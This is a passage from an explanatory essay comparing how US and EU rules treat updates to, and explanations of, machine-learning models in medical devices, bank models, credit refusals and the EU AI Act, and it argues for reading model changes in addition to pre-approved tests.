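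One of the FDA's examples is an intensive-care alarm whose maker wants fewer false alarms. The plan allows retraining if false alarms fall significantly and the share of emergencies detected stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is two percentage points. If a retrained version detects 89% and gives significantly fewer false alarms, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new application. But the maker has to apply again if it wants to advertise that the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, because the plan included no way to test that claim.

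Makers must also submit a new application for a new intended use, for most changes to the patients or conditions the device is for, and generally for changes to the plan itself. They usually need one for a planned change too if they depart from the protocol. Devices that deviate from their plans are generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to have them seized. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version includes a flowchart to help makers decide when to apply.

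The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the version it replaces, which directly guards against bio-creep. A version of the alarm that detected 87% of emergencies would fail because it would be three points below the original, even if the previous version had detected 88%. The maker must record the failure and not release the version. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, which leaves some room for a version to pass by chance. The FDA therefore also suggests that makers explain how they will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse.

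A plan doesn't have to limit changes in the model's form. A maker can plan to change the number of layers in a neural network if it justifies the change. A plan for a decision tree could allow any retraining that kept detection and false alarms within limits, even if it replaced every question in the tree. The FDA does suggest "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates, and a maker could use these to limit how far a curve or a cut-off may move. The FDA also recommends telling users about each change and the device's current performance, but a doctor might learn that a new version gives fewer false alarms without learning which questions it contains.

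### What American banks have to validate

On 17 April 2026, three banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A decision tree learned from past loans probably counts as a model, but a checklist that a loan officer wrote from experience probably doesn't.

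The regulators say that a model's risk increases with its complexity, but they don't tell banks to use simple models. A bank can judge whether a model is conceptually sound by examining the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the regulators suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore compare a black-box model with another model without ever trying to explain how the black box works.

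Regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Inspection needs similar conditions to work.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, although an urgent business need can justify using it earlier with extra limits or monitoring. How often they validate it after that depends partly on how often and how extensively they change it. SR 11-7 had called for a review of every model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no interval. That makes sense for a model that never changes, but a bank that retrains monthly has to decide for itself when the changes have become large enough to check.

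The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. In the same bulletin, it rescinded 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

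### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have one enforceable duty that depends on understanding a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

For a scoring system, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for debt, 10 for savings and 20 for time in a job, while people who only just passed average 30, 25 and 24. The applicant falls short by 25, 15 and 4 points, so the lender reports debt and savings as the main reasons. The same method works for an additive model, which uses curves in place of points. A black box doesn't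 assign points to each factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to produce similar values.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. It added in a footnote that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. No other American financial regulator had come as close to saying that a model could be illegal because people cannot interpret it.

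The bureau withdrew this document, Circular 2022-03, on 12 May 2025. The duty to give reasons is in the act, so it remains in force, and a lender still can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. But the bureau no longer officially states that the act can rule out a model altogether.

The bureau has since weakened Regulation B in other ways. On 29 October 2026 two civil-rights and community groups sued over its removal or narrowing of three protections, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The bureau's original proposal, from November 2025, kept the duty to give reasons but would have ended liability under the act for policies that have unequal effects without any intent to discriminate. If a tree refused people because of their old addresses, an auditor could still find the question about addresses by reading the tree, but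 a refused applicant would have weaker legal grounds for getting it removed. Regulators are still concerned about proxies, and in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Regulation B also lets lenders give very short reasons, such as "length of residence", without saying whether it was too short or by how much. A new Colorado law will give people more information from 1 January 2027. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. A customer with a wrong entry in their file, as Glenn Rodríguez had at his parole hearing, could then find it and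 get it corrected. But the data alone wouldn't show whether the mistake had changed the result.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest general requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits, as well as AI in some products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Because this requirement is about outputs, a maker can try to meet it by adding explanations to a black box. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The article sets no standard for how faithful explanations must be.

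Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, though the act can't guarantee that a busy caseworker will stay aware of it. A readable model would make several of these tasks easier, but the article doesn't require one.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as credit and benefits decisions, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

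A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the act expressly exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

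Suppose a lender documents a plan to retrain its decision tree every month on the latest loans and to release a new version only if accuracy stays above 72%. Each new tree that passes is a planned change, even if its first question is different. Without such a plan, the lender would have to decide whether each new tree affected compliance, and it could argue that one with the same purpose and accuracy did not.

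This resembles the FDA's approach, except that for credit, benefits and most other listed uses, makers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A lender that builds its own model can therefore approve its own plan for changing it, and an authority might look at the plan only after something went wrong. Under Article 15 of the act, makers must also reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will feed back into its later training data.

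The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### The EU Court's ruling on credit scores

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

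The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

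The ruling only partly supports the case for readable models. The phrase "actually applied" seems to exclude a post-hoc explanation that gives a plausible reason the model never used, which makes compliance easier for a lender with a readable model. But a lender can't satisfy the Court by publishing a long decision tree without explaining it to applicants. And a lender with a black-box model can still truthfully report that $3,000 less debt would have led to approval.

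### Does approving a procedure replace reading the model?

| Rules | Must the model be readable? | What happens when it changes? |
|---|---|---|
| US, exempt medical software | No, but doctors must be able to review the basis for its advice | No FDA review if it still meets the conditions |
| US, medical devices | No | Planned changes go ahead under an approved plan, and other significant changes need a new application |
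| US, bank models (SR 26-2) | No, interpretability is one option | The bank decides when to validate again |
| US, credit refusals | No, but lenders must give specific and accurate reasons | Each new refusal needs its own reasons |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but users must be able to interpret the output | Planned changes are exempt, and substantial modifications need a new assessment |
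| EU data protection law | No, but people can ask how an automated decision used their data | Each new decision is open to the same request |

Where these regulations control new versions at all, they mostly settle the procedure in advance. This works well for tests, because a maker can write down a test and its pass mark before the new version exists. It works less well for reading the model, because reviewers may not know beforehand what to look for. The pneumonia researchers were not looking for a rule about asthma, but they recognised it as dangerous when they saw it. A model with the same rule would have passed an approved test on patients from the same hospitals.

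A plan can still preserve what earlier readers found. Once somebody has noticed the asthma rule, the hospital can add an automated test to check that asthma never lowers the predicted risk in any later version. The test can cover every possible patient if the model is a tree or an additive model, but it may only be able to try examples if the model is a black box. Over the years, a collection of such tests could become a good defence against old faults returning, but it can't include a test for a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

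Suppose each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious new fault that the approved tests miss. Over eleven updates, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. Having someone also read the changes each month helps, but how much depends on the reader. The chance that a fault gets through falls to about 8% if the reader catches 60% of these faults, and to about 15% if the reader catches 25%.

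Regulators have good reasons not to require inspection of every updated model. Nobody can read a neural network that analyses X-rays the way they can read a small decision tree, and patients would wait longer for improvements if an agency had to approve every version of every device. The British liver scheme shows that slow updates can also do harm. These reasons are much weaker for models that use tabular data, where a readable model often loses little accuracy and a reviewer may need to read only a few changed curves.

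For those models, regulators could keep their current procedures and add a few requirements. A plan could limit how much the model's form may change, require someone to read the differences before release, and set a date for rereading the whole model. Makers can already offer this in an FDA plan or in their AI Act documentation. Under SR 26-2, banks could similarly count a new first question as a large change, even if accuracy stays the same. These steps are currently voluntary, so a company can let its readable model change beyond recognition and still follow the rules.

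Individuals' rights leave a different gap because they concern decisions already made. None of these rules would have required the bank to keep its $12,000 debt limit for the woman who sold her car on its advice.
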